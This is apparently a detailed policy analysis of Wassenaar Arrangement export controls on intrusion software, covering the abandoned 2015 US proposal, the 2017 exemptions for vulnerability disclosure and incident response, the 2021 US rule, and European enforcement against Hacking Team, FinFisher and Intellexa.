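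Companies complained mainly about the number of licences and the time they would take. At the hearing, Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec said that it needed fewer than a dozen licences and would need at least 1,000 more under the proposed rule. She said an application took six months on average to prepare. BIS had estimated 58 minutes for its standard form and considered the extra questions routine. Symantec had an interest in giving a high figure, but BIS's estimate left out the work of establishing what a complex product contains.

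Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described a case from the previous year. A researcher in Poland, working for a Dutch company, had reported a serious flaw. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the fix were in India. Mulholland listed the licences this work would have required under the proposal, but he counted too many. He included one for sending information from the United States to Canada, which the proposal exempted, and one for sending it from Poland to the Netherlands, although EU law lets most dual-use items move freely between member states. He also counted exploit code, which BIS had said was not controlled. VMware could still have needed licences to send technical explanations to India and to share them with foreign staff in its US offices.

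Cristin Flynn Goodwin of Microsoft gave the example of a German company that suspects an intruder in its network and calls in an American security firm. BIS would probably have treated the firm's licence application favourably, since the two would have a contract. But the firm would still have had to wait for the licence before bringing in its tools, possibly for weeks, with the intruder inside the network.

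The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) added two constitutional objections. It argued that requiring licenses for explanations and code would be a prior restraint, meaning that people would need government permission before they could speak. US courts rarely allow this. It also argued that the rule was too vague to carry criminal penalties, and cited the 32 answers as proof that even experts could not understand it. To support the prior restraint argument, it relied on its victory in *Bernstein*, a case about publishing encryption code. An appeals court ruled in 1999 that requiring a government license to publish such code was a prior restraint, but it later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion did not settle the question. Still, a court challenge was likely, and the foundation predicted years of litigation. It thought a rule limited to certain users or uses would have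 a much better chance of surviving.

### The groups that wanted to keep the control

Some of the sharpest critics of the wording still wanted a control. Anderson wrote the joint comment with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch, Access, the Center for Democracy & Technology and New America's Open Technology Institute. While they were preparing it, someone leaked Hacking Team's internal files, which showed sales to governments such as those of Ethiopia, Bahrain and Sudan. The groups saw this as confirmation that the trade needed oversight.

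They asked BIS to restore the exemption for retail software and to broadly permit testing tools going to private customers. They wanted the control on know-how to apply only when the recipient was a government or the purpose was military or law enforcement. They also asked BIS to drop the terms "zero-day" and "rootkit".

The leaked emails supported their case for looking at the buyer. Brokers such as the French firm VUPEN had offered Hacking Team exploits with descriptions of the flaws, much like those a researcher would send to the manufacturer. Anderson and the groups concluded that only the contract and the recipient separated a responsible bug report from a sale to a spyware company. Netragard, another broker, admitted that it had not known who would use its exploits and publicly called for regulation.

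In other respects, the groups asked for a stricter rule than BIS had proposed. They opposed favourable treatment for allied governments and wanted BIS to presume against licensing sales to any buyer with a record of human rights abuses. They also wanted applicants to have to submit their advertising, since companies describe a product differently to police forces than to network administrators. The groups noted that the US definition of a government user left out telephone companies and internet providers, such as the state telephone company that hosted FinFly ISP in Turkmenistan.

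A rule based on the buyer also has problems, because governments run emergency response teams that need bug reports, and some of these teams may have to pass the reports on to intelligence agencies. The joint comment therefore recommended considering the intended use as well as the user. Privacy International proposed a similar limit, under which exporters would need a licence only if they knew a government might use the item for surveillance. It conceded that this would be hard to enforce, but pointed out that most spyware companies openly sell only to governments.

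Supporters of a control disagreed about whether to fix it in the US rule, the Wassenaar list, or both. The joint comment expressed confidence that BIS could solve the problems without changing the Wassenaar wording. Privacy International wanted the Wassenaar members to change the list as well. In its separate comment, the Electronic Frontier Foundation urged BIS to seek changes to the list first, at the members' meeting in December 2015, and then write a new US rule.

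### The withdrawal

BIS gave up the proposal on 29 July 2015, nine days after the comment period closed. A Commerce Department spokesman told Reuters that day that there would be a second version, and that "you can infer from that that the first one will be withdrawn", but the department gave no date for the new version. The Washington Times (2015) reported the announcement the next day and listed Google, Facebook and Senator Charles Schumer among the opponents. Schumer had complained that the rule forced companies and power utilities to fight cyberattacks "with one hand tied behind their backs".

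In December, more than 120 members of Congress from both parties wrote to the national security adviser, Susan Rice, warning that the licensing rules could weaken the country's defences. At the January hearing, Wolf said that the government was still reviewing the comments and had decided only that it would not adopt the rule as proposed. Companies now wanted more than a better US rule, and Mulholland argued that even a perfect one would not help VMware receive reports from researchers in other countries, who had to follow their own governments' versions of the controls.

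### Did the controls chill research?

Most of the evidence in the comments consisted of predictions. Symantec's figure of 1,000 licences was an estimate, and Mulholland warned that small research companies would stop reporting flaws or sell them on the underground market. The US rule never took effect, so nobody could test these predictions. The few observed cases come from countries that had already adopted the Wassenaar entries or from companies trying to comply with them.

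The best-documented case is Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for breaking into phones and computers. Its sponsor, the Zero Day Initiative, then owned by Hewlett-Packard (HP), bought each flaw on the spot and immediately sent the details to the product's maker. The contest faced legal concerns before BIS published its proposal. Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* (2015) reported that the organisers had warned contestants that exploits were subject to export controls and advised them to consult a lawyer. HP still sponsored the contest in Vancouver that spring.

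HP then pulled out of the mobile version of the hacking contest, planned for Tokyo in November 2015. In a message to a security mailing list, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, the conference organiser Dragos Ruiu (2015) called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. In a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, HP blamed the difficulty of getting licences in real time. Jewel Timpe, who managed threat research at HP, told Threatpost that the company had found no quick and clear way to transfer the flaws legally during the contest. HP reportedly spent more than a million dollars on legal advice. Timpe would not confirm the figure, though Ruiu insisted it was real.

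The case shows real harm, but the US proposal did not cause it. HP withdrew from the contest because of Japan's rules, and BIS had already abandoned its own version when this was reported. HP and Ruiu both found Canada's rules clearer, although Canada was applying the same Wassenaar entries. How each government wrote and explained its rules therefore made a large difference. Ruiu planned to hold the contest anyway and give the flaws to the manufacturers' representatives in Japan, so that the details would not have to go through the United States.

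The sponsor, the Zero Day Initiative, returned to Tokyo in 2016 "after taking a year off to do some paperwork", according to its announcement, reproduced in QuoVadis's forum post *Presenting Mobile Pwn2Own 2016* (2016). It awarded $215,000 there that October for flaws in an Android phone and an iPhone, according to eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016). The Wassenaar members had not yet amended the entries, so a well-funded organisation could evidently find a way to comply. It may have helped that the initiative now belonged to Trend Micro, which has its headquarters in Tokyo, an advantage that an independent researcher would not have had.

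The evidence for the other cases is weaker. McGuire testified that Symantec was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers studied the rules, and that other American companies had reduced their research with foreign partners. She did not name the product or the companies. The British researcher who left exploits out of an academic paper was a student at Northumbria University, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation says the university's ethics board removed the material. The foundation did not believe the controls required this and blamed their vague wording, which can lead a cautious institution to withhold more than it legally has to.

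Vann Van Diepen, a senior State Department official, responded to such criticism at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing. He said that most other Wassenaar members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy", and that members could apply it flexibly because it was in the least sensitive part of the list. His department had negotiated the entries, so he had reason to defend them. HP's withdrawal and the complaints about the British guidance show there had been some controversy. The comparison with other members is also imperfect, since EU exporters still had the exemption for retail software that BIS wanted to remove.

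Even so, VMware's own testimony partly supports Van Diepen. Mulholland said that more than half of the flaws reported to the company in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries, and described recent work with several small research companies in Europe. Reports continued even though the EU controls were in force all that year. Some of the researchers may not have needed a licence, and others may not have known about the rules. Neither side produced a count of reports from before and after the controls, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. The evidence shows expensive legal advice, delays and a few cases of excessive caution, but no general collapse in vulnerability research.

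Van Diepen admitted that the US proposal had "missed the mark". His colleague Ann Ganzer, whose office handled conventional arms controls, went further and questioned the 2013 agreement. According to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016), she told the same hearing that if she had known then what she knew now, "clearly we would have negotiated differently".

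## The renegotiation of 2016–2017 and the US rule of 2021

By early 2016, the US government had abandoned its proposed rule and still hadn't applied the entries it had agreed to in 2013. On 1 March, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to several of the companies and associations that had commented on the proposal. In the main passage, which Maurer quotes, she told them that the United States had proposed "to eliminate the controls on technology required for the development" of intrusion software. This meant deleting 4.E.1.c, the entry on know-how. She promised only further discussion of the other two entries, which cover spyware consoles and the software that delivers spyware.

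Some later accounts attribute more to her than the quoted passage supports. Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin (2019), in *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, write that she committed the government to seeking the deletion of all the intrusion software controls.

### Why a better US rule was not enough

BIS itself had added the presumption against zero-day exploits and removed the exemption for retail software, so it could have reversed both decisions in a second draft. But the control on explaining how an exploit works came from the Wassenaar list, which BIS could not change alone. Wolf told Congress that some commenters believed no government could apply the Wassenaar control without seriously harming cybersecurity (quoted in Hall, 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*).

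Even if BIS had written a generous exception for bug reports into US law, researchers abroad would still have had to follow their own governments' rules, as Mulholland had told Congress. To help them, the members had to change the shared list, and each government then had to adopt the change.

The United States could also have left the entries out of its law permanently, since the Wassenaar Arrangement has no means of enforcement. But Pritzker still wanted to limit the spread of intrusion tools for national security reasons. Maurer thought the delay was already reducing US influence, because the country was reacting to how other states applied the controls when it could have been setting the standard.

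Pritzker warned that she could not predict whether all 41 Wassenaar members would agree to revise the controls. Maurer, writing two days after her letter, did not think a major revision was feasible, because most members had already put the entries into national law and their experts had many other items to review. He also described a trade-off in the wording. Narrow text needs amending sooner as technology changes, but broad text requires exporters to place more trust in officials not to apply it too strictly.

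### The security researchers on the US delegation

Congressman Langevin said in *Langevin Statement on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session* that national security adviser Susan Rice and her team settled the US position, the State Department argued for it in Vienna, and BIS consulted people who work in cybersecurity.

Two outside experts advised the delegation: Katie Moussouris, who ran the security company Luta Security, and Iain Mulholland of VMware, who had testified against the US proposal that January. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, Moussouris recalls that they took part in the technical working group's meetings from June 2016 until the vote in December 2017, without representing any US department. They were there to help clarify the wording so that it would not disrupt internet defence. Both came from the security industry,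 although Maurer had urged the government to include human rights groups in the discussions too.

### The small change of 2016

According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*, the US delegation wanted to exempt from the controls exploit code that researchers send each other and testing code that moves within an organisation. The members agreed to neither exemption at the December 2016 plenary and left 4.E.1.c unchanged. The Wassenaar Arrangement's summary of that year's changes lists one amendment on intrusion software, to the opening words of 4.A.5 and 4.D.4.

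Those entries had covered products specially designed for the "operation" of intrusion software or for "communication with" it. The members replaced both terms with "command and control". Bratus had feared that the old wording covered the sealed environments in which antivirus companies interact with captured malware. These environments communicate with the malware but don't direct an attack, so the new wording probably doesn't cover them.

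Commercial testing suites got no such relief, because their consoles do direct attack programs on other machines.

Langevin said the changes were needed but "simply insufficient". He asked the incoming Trump administration to keep negotiating and to hold off on a US rule until the text improved. In February 2017, he and six other House members, from both parties, urged the new national security adviser, Michael Flynn, to reopen the talks, the software industry group BSA (2017) reported.

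### The exemptions of 2017

In December 2017 the members again kept 4.E.1.c but exempted the two activities that defenders had worried about most. They also exempted software updates from 4.D.4. Both the old and the new 4.D.4 cover software "specially designed or modified for" certain functions. The table compares the text in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (14) 2* (2015) with that in its 2022 list.

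| Part of 4.D.4 | Old text | New text | Changed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled functions | "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with," intrusion software | "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software | 2016 |
| Exemption | None | Software that only provides updates or upgrades, on two conditions | 2017 |

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) dates both changes to 2017, but King's slides for the Wassenaar Arrangement already contained the words "command and control" five months before that year's plenary.

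The exemption for updates applies only if the owner or administrator of the receiving system has authorised the update and the updated product is neither intrusion software nor a tool that 4.D.4 controls. Lichtenbaum and colleagues think the members needed the exemption to keep common products, such as self-updating antivirus programs, out of the control. The second condition stops spyware vendors from using the exemption. Gamma's customers infected people through fake software updates, and a vendor might argue that a target who clicked "install" had authorised one. But the installed product would still be intrusion software, so the exemption would not apply.

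The other two exemptions are in a note to 4.E.1, the entry on technology:

- **Vulnerability disclosure** means identifying a vulnerability or reporting it to people or organisations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.
- **Cyber incident response** means exchanging "necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with people or organisations who have that same responsibility, in order to deal with the incident.

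The exemption for vulnerability disclosure lets a researcher explain to a manufacturer how she got past a product's defences, whether or not anyone has used the flaw in an attack. The exemption for incident response covers information about an attack, so a company that has found an intruder in its network can send a foreign investigator an analysis of the intruder's control program.

Both exemptions apply to 4.E.1.c and to 4.E.1.a, which covers know-how about spyware consoles and other listed computer items. They cover information and assistance, but not equipment or software. Researchers' tools fall under 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, where neither exemption applies, although CyberScoop reported at the time, citing Moussouris, that researchers doing this work would no longer need a licence to sell or share their tools abroad. Moussouris gave the example of defenders in several countries shutting down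 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They may need to exchange both the attackers' control software and their analysis of it, but the wording of the list exempts only the analysis.

Under the new text, the researcher in Ohio can privately explain her exploit to the German lock maker without a licence or a promise to publish, because the maker is responsible for the repair. The toolkit she used to generate the exploit is still controlled software. If she taught her Indian colleague, who has no part in repairing the lock, how to build exploits, that know-how would probably be controlled too.

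The members also recorded that the exemptions do not reduce national authorities' rights to check compliance, and in a separate statement attributed this to the exemptions' "end-use nature". Most entries on the Dual-Use List describe what an item is, so an official can examine the item to determine whether it is controlled. These exemptions depend on who receives the information and why, so an official may need to ask for related correspondence as well as the document.

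The exemptions also largely settled the disagreement over bug reports between King's slides and the British guidance of 2015, so exporters could rely on agreed text, which is safer than relying on an official's presentation.

Hinck noted that the members had not explained how the exemptions apply to particular kinds of items, and that the broad definition of intrusion software might still catch legitimate tools used for other purposes. The 2022 list still has the two conditions from 2013. The members also kept the word "generation" in both rounds, so 4.D.4 can still cover the programs that Bratus described, which find flaws and prove each one by writing a working exploit.

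### The US rule and the time it took

The United States took more than four years to apply even the amended entries. BIS said after the 2017 plenary that it might seek more changes at Wassenaar, publish a rule or ask for more public comments. On 24 October 2018 it brought the 2017 Wassenaar list into US law but, as Lichtenbaum and colleagues report, left out the entries on intrusion software and internet surveillance.

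BIS published its second attempt, *Information Security Controls* (2021), on 21 October 2021. The rule was due to take effect on 19 January 2022, but a week before that date BIS postponed it until March. It lists tools and know-how for intrusion software, along with internet surveillance systems, in the revised Wassenaar wording and with the Wassenaar exemptions. BIS also created a licence exception that sorts exports mainly by end user, as Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) explains. Private customers in most countries can receive the listed items without a licence, while governments that the United States regards as a security or proliferation concern generally cannot. In some countries where private customers would normally need a licence, the exception still allows exports to them for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. These exports can include tools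 as well as information, so BIS went further than the Wassenaar members had. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission.

The rule also solved the problem of transfers within a company, which the Wassenaar members had not. Under the new exception, a US company can send a testing tool to its own office in most countries without a licence. The Ohio researcher could also generally send her toolkit to the German lock maker without one.

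From the 2013 agreement to US application took eight years and three months:

| Step | Date | Time since the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Members adopt the entries | 4 December 2013 | |
| EU applies them | 31 December 2014 | Almost 13 months |
| Pritzker announces the US request to delete 4.E.1.c | 1 March 2016 | Almost 2 years 3 months |
| Members adopt "command and control" | December 2016 | 3 years |
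| Members adopt the exemptions | December 2017 | 4 years |
| BIS publishes the US rule | 21 October 2021 | 7 years 10 months |
| US rule takes effect | March 2022 | 8 years 3 months |

According to Maurer, the United States usually takes six months to apply Wassenaar changes. It took a little over eight months to apply the 2016 list, which came into effect there on 15 August 2017 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2017), and about ten and a half months to apply most of the 2017 list.

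### A successful repair or a slow one

Moussouris called the 2017 agreement a victory "not of perfection, but of progress". There is a good case for her view. People who handled software flaws for a living joined the delegation, explained how the text would affect their work and helped write definitions that every member accepted. Hinck reports that the White House cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, praised the result, as did Langevin, who had been disappointed a year earlier. The members evidently found the two definitions useful, since by 2022 they had extended them to the Munitions List entry on software.

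The members also moved fairly quickly once asked, agreeing to the exemptions in the second annual round, 21 months after Pritzker's letter. An exemption was probably easier to accept than a deletion because states that valued the control on know-how could keep it, along with their right to check anyone who claimed to be exempt.

The process looks slower when measured from 2013. Critics were asking for a narrower reading in 2014, but the members took until the end of 2017 to correct the control on know-how. Even then they left the definition of intrusion software unchanged, and in the United States only the US rule eased the controls on testing tools. A company that makes a new kind of product every year could go through several generations in that time.

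Yet the need for consensus explains less than half of the delay in applying the controls. By December 2017 the United States had a text that its own delegation had helped to write and could apply it without any other state's permission. It took another four years and three months to do so.

The delay also did little harm to American defenders, because the government left the entries out of US law while it negotiated. But it undermined the purpose of the control. For eight years, US companies did not need a licence under these entries to export a spyware console, although US encryption rules still covered many such products.

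The members can also correct numerical thresholds faster than verbal definitions. In the same 2017 session that produced the exemptions, they raised the threshold for controlled computers from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's summary for that year. By the end of 2022 it had reached 70. Engineers can agree on a figure by looking at what the market sells, but the definition of intrusion software contained no figure to adjust, so every correction meant negotiating over words.

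The two exemptions should last longer than either. A report that helps a manufacturer repair a flaw remains vulnerability disclosure whatever technique the researcher used to find it. Maurer's trade-off between broad wording that lasts and narrow wording that goes out of date therefore applies mainly to descriptions of technology. Two annual rounds is too long to wait to correct a description of technology that changes every few months, but it is acceptable for an exemption based on purpose, which the members may not need to revise again.

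## How European states applied the controls to spyware companies

The EU applied the entries more than seven years before the United States did, so it has a longer record of how the controls affected the companies that prompted them. The best-known cases are Hacking Team, FinFisher and Intellexa, and each exposed a different weakness in the controls.

### Hacking Team and Italian discretion

Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold governments a spyware system called Galileo. In March 2014, before the entries became EU law, campaigners wrote to the Italian export authorities to warn them about the company. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, the letter cited evidence from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that authorities in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the company's product. The campaigners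 asked Italy to impose its own catch-all control without waiting for the new entries.

On 3 April 2015, Italy's Ministry of Economic Development gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it sell its Galileo spyware in 46 countries without seeking further approval, as Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* reports. The countries included Australia, Canada and Switzerland, but also Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

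Three months later, a leak of Hacking Team's internal files exposed more than a million emails, according to IBTimes UK's *Italy's Hacking Team loses license to sell abroad*. The customers that rights groups singled out from the files included Ethiopia and Bahrain, both of which Italy had just approved as export destinations.

The ministry revoked the licence in spring 2016, about nine months after the leak, when it had two years left to run. The ministry cited "changed political circumstances" in several markets but named no country, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. Italy was then in a bitter dispute with Egypt over the torture and murder of Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher, in Cairo. The dispute probably influenced the decision more than any new evidence of misuse, since Citizen Lab's evidence about Egypt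 was already at least two years old.

Hacking Team could still export after Italy revoked its licence. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reports that the company now had to apply for each country separately, and that its spokesman, Eric Rabe, said it expected to get approvals. EU statistics do not identify exporters, so outsiders cannot tell what Italy approved afterwards.

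Italy had broken no Wassenaar rule, since the founding text leaves each licensing decision to the state concerned. According to *Export Controls and Spyware*, a SIPRI study by Bromley and Maletta (2025), the members' guidelines advise governments to consider human rights when they export conventional weapons, but contain no such advice for dual-use items. EU law goes a little further by requiring member states to consider the EU's criteria for arms exports, which include the risk of internal repression, when the buyer is an army or a security service. But the EU's guidance on those criteria was written for weapons and doesn't explain how to judge a spyware sale.

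A government can also use its discretion to be stricter than its neighbours. In 2015, Switzerland adopted a rule requiring officials to refuse a licence for internet or mobile surveillance equipment if they have reason to believe the final recipient will use it for repression.

### FinFisher and the problem of proof

Germany licensed far less than Italy. In June 2019 its government confirmed to parliament that it had not approved any exports of intrusion software since the licensing requirement began, according to *Illegal Spyware Exports* by GFF, a German civil rights group that later helped bring the case against FinFisher. Yet recent versions of FinFisher's FinSpy kept appearing in Turkey, Egypt and Myanmar, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *FinFisher ceases business operations following a criminal complaint*.

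Munich prosecutors allege that FinFisher's managers responded to the new licensing requirement by moving the paperwork for sensitive contracts to a company in Bulgaria, while still running the business from Munich. They believe this is how the software reached Turkey. Their statement, reproduced in WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023), says the requirement "posed an existential threat" to FinFisher.

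At the end of January 2015, about a month after the requirement took effect, the group signed a contract worth €5.04 million to supply Turkey with software, hardware, support and training. The Bulgarian company's stated customer was a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara. The prosecutors say no such directorate existed and the real customer was the Turkish intelligence service, MIT.

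A Bulgarian seller would have been useful because most dual-use items move freely within the EU. Bromley and Maletta point out that the surveillance entries are not in Annex IV of the EU regulation, the short list of items that need a licence even between member states. German officials would therefore have had no application to examine when software went from Munich to Bulgaria. The onward sale to Turkey still required a licence, but the Bulgarian authorities would normally have handled that application. Bromley and Maletta recommend adding more surveillance tools to Annex IV so that officials can see transfers between member states.

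The case began with a copy of FinSpy from a fake version of a Turkish opposition campaign site. In the summer of 2017, the site offered the program as an app for people going to anti-government demonstrations, according to the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR). Technical analysts found that this version of FinSpy was produced after the licensing requirement began. Germany had issued no licences, so GFF and its partners argued that FinFisher had exported it illegally, probably between October 2016 and June 2017.

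This was good evidence that a recent version of FinSpy had reached Turkey, but it did not show who had sent it or from where. The contract that prosecutors later described also predated the complainants' earliest date for the export by more than a year and a half. Investigators needed company records to establish a crime, and the companies were in several countries. Duane Morris' *Germany* (2023) lists Sweden, Cyprus, Malaysia, Bulgaria and Romania as states that cooperated.

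| Step in the FinFisher case | Date |
|---|---|
| Alleged contract with Turkey | End of January 2015 |
| FinSpy appears on the fake opposition site | Summer 2017 |
| Four civil society groups file a criminal complaint | July 2019 |
| Investigators search premises in Germany and Romania | October 2020 |
| Prosecutors announce the seizure of company accounts, and FinFisher files for insolvency | March 2022 |
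| Prosecutors charge four former managers | May 2023 |

More than eight years passed between the contract and the charges. GFF attributes much of the difficulty of such prosecutions to complicated company structures spread across borders. The investigation followed a complaint from campaigners and journalists rather than a routine audit.

The complainants credit the investigation with closing FinFisher. However, Cybersecurity Help's *Former FinFisher execs charged with selling spyware to Turkey* reports that the insolvency kept prosecutors from seizing the money the firm had allegedly made illegally. Both claims may be right, because freezing a company's accounts can stop its business without letting the state keep the money.

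The managers could face three months to five years in prison. The minimum rises to one year for anyone who acted for a foreign secret service, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany*. ECCHR's chronology ends with the charges of May 2023, and there is no public sign of a trial or verdict since, so the prosecutors' account remains an allegation.

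### Intellexa and the choice of country

Intellexa, a group of companies in different countries, sold spyware called Predator. In July 2023, the US government added four of these companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. They were Intellexa SA in Greece, Intellexa Limited in Ireland, Cytrox Holdings in Hungary and Cytrox AD in North Macedonia.

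The control list applies to the group in all of these locations, because Greece, Ireland and Hungary are in the EU and North Macedonia has copied the EU list into its own law. A company could still gain by choosing among them if some licensing offices were more lenient or less watchful than others.

Greece seems to have been lenient. In December 2022 the Greek newspaper Kathimerini, drawing on a New York Times story, reported that the government had admitted licensing Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar (cited in Bromley and Maletta). In May 2023, members of the European Parliament accused Cyprus, Greece and Bulgaria of routinely flouting EU export restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Germany charges spyware firm with violating dual-use export controls* (2023).

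Intellexa may therefore have chosen its locations partly for their licensing offices, though companies also choose countries for their taxes, staff or customers. Outsiders often cannot find out which state approved a sale. In 2019, Novalpina Capital, then the owner of the Israeli spyware company NSO Group, claimed that NSO had export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both governments denied it.

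A Greek court sentenced Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and three other executives to prison after the company's Predator spyware was used against more than 90 public figures in Greece, as Citizen Lab's *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026) reports. The convictions were for wiretapping, not illegal exports, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*. Export controls do not govern how a customer uses spyware in the seller's own country. Prosecutors are now examining whether the four defendants and others committed further offences, according to EDRi's *Predatorgate*.

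The United States instead acted against the companies by name. After the Entity List additions, the Treasury imposed financial sanctions in 2024 on people and companies linked to Intellexa. A company cannot escape such measures by moving an office to another country, though its owners can try to trade under a new name. Bromley and Maletta write that US export controls and sanctions are widely credited with significantly affecting the companies they targeted.

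### Vendors outside the Arrangement

Bromley and Maletta counted 43 companies that made spyware in August 2025. Israel had the most, with 11, followed by Italy with nine and India with five. By their figures, 18 of the 43 were in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement: Israel, China, the United Arab Emirates, Cyprus, North Macedonia and Singapore. The count is probably incomplete for China and Russia, where the researchers had fewer sources.

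All of these countries except China have put the Wassenaar dual-use list, or the EU list that contains it, into national law. But Israel's controls on intrusion software are less strict than those the members agreed in 2013, according to *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025), which summarises a white paper for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Like the members, Israel decides for itself which customers to approve, though it doesn't take part in their exchange of information about refused sales. NSO, whose Pegasus spyware caused an international scandal in 2021, is an Israeli company.

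A vendor can also try to avoid the controls by moving to a country outside the Arrangement. Export controls apply to what crosses a country's border, so a company that moves its programmers, servers and sales staff abroad may have nothing left to export from the country it left. FinFisher reportedly moved its intrusion software work to offices in countries outside the Arrangement after the members adopted the controls. If the Munich prosecutors are right, at least part of the move was only on paper, and German law still applied to what the managers did from Munich.

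Not every vendor wanted to move. One EU manufacturer of network surveillance systems told SIPRI researchers that being under export control had advantages, including the chance of more political and economic support from its own government. A licence can also reassure customers. These benefits give established companies a reason to stay, though probably not companies whose best customers would fail a human rights test.

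### Licences and refusals

The EU publishes some figures on exports of surveillance tools, which Bromley and Maletta have collected. The figures are for licences until 2021 and for applications in 2022. The last column gives refusals for all types of surveillance tools combined.

| Year | Intrusion software | Internet surveillance | Mobile phone interception | Refusals, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
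| 2015 | 7 | 10 | 98 | No figure |
| 2016 | 25 | 3 | 111 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 8 | 168 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | 20 | 127 | No figure |
| 2019 | 8 | 5 | 31 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 3 | 24 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1 | 96 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 applications | 16 applications | 216 applications | 37 |

The intrusion software figures are surprisingly low. Symantec alone had expected to need at least 1,000 more licences under the 2015 US proposal, but the whole EU never reported more than 25 in a year. The retail exemption, which the EU kept, may have covered most testing tools. Another possible explanation is that many exporters did not apply for licences.

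Officials did sometimes refuse licences. In 2017, the only year with a breakdown, member states refused 13 of the 29 applications they decided for intrusion software tools, but only about one in nine for mobile phone interception equipment. In that year at least, governments treated spyware with more suspicion than phone interception equipment.

But the number of licences is a poor measure of the amount of trade. One licence can cover a single console or, like Hacking Team's, sales to 46 countries. Some of the licences may also have been for advanced penetration-testing tools or exploits. In 2022, only 14 of the 27 member states supplied figures for surveillance tools.

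The figures are even less useful for destinations. The EU's first report under its new rules, published in January 2025, breaks down the 2022 applications by category and destination but gives only overall totals for approvals and refusals. Readers can see that companies applied to sell to a certain country, but not whether the government agreed. Switzerland, by contrast, publishes enough detail to identify the spyware licences it grants and denies.

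### The EU's 2021 reform

The EU revised its dual-use regulation in 2021, partly because campaigners and members of the European Parliament thought the Wassenaar entries left gaps and that governments applied them unevenly. The new version, known as the recast, took effect that September. It defines "cyber-surveillance items" as dual-use items specially designed to watch people covertly by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems.

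Article 5 is a catch-all for such items when they are not on the control list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Officials can therefore stop a sale without first agreeing on a technical description of the product.

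Governments have hardly used the new power. Bromley and Maletta found no reports of authorities informing exporters under Article 5, or of exporters notifying authorities. By October 2024, five member states had adopted standing licence requirements under the article, and the EU had not used a procedure that lets all members jointly control an unlisted item. The duty to report is also weak because it depends on what the exporter knows, so a company that makes few enquiries about its customers has less to report.

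Another amendment may help officials defend a refusal. Since April 2025 the EU's arms export criteria have required states to refuse a licence where there is a clear risk that an item might "facilitate" repression, as well as where it might be used to commit it. In many countries a company can challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to show that the export risked contributing to a serious abuse. This is harder to show for spyware than for a rifle, because the spyware may only locate a dissident whom the police then arrest and torture.

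The reform did not settle the long-standing question of whether giving customers remote access to spyware counts as an export. Some vendors now keep the software on their own servers and let customers log in, and states differ over how to treat this, as SIPRI researchers warned in an analysis covered by WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025). The EU is working on common guidelines that should address the question. Officials face the same problem with hosted access to AI models.

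### Two verdicts on the controls

Critics can point out that after 2014 Italy approved sales to repressive governments, FinSpy reached countries for which Germany had issued no licence, and new scandals involved Predator and Pegasus. ECCHR's legal director, Miriam Saage-Maass, said in 2023 that companies like FinFisher had been able to export "almost unhindered" despite the European rules. Korzak is more measured but also finds the controls inherently limited, because they cover a small subset of commercial spyware, do not bind non-members and depend on how uniformly states apply them.

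The defence of the controls starts with FinFisher, because the 2013 entries created the licensing requirement that its managers allegedly broke. Without that requirement, the sale to Turkey might have been lawful. The older encryption rules might have supplied another charge, but they were a weak basis for controlling spyware. The prosecutors' description of an existential threat also suggests that the managers took the new rule seriously enough to devise a scheme to avoid it. Bromley and Maletta conclude that export controls and sanctions have produced "significant results", although they want wider coverage and more consistent enforcement.

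Defenders of the controls have a good case that they made some sales riskier and let prosecutors pursue companies based in states willing to enforce them. Critics have the better case on the total supply of spyware, because nobody has shown that it fell. A customer refused by Germany could look to Italy or Israel, and FinFisher's closure did not remove the demand.

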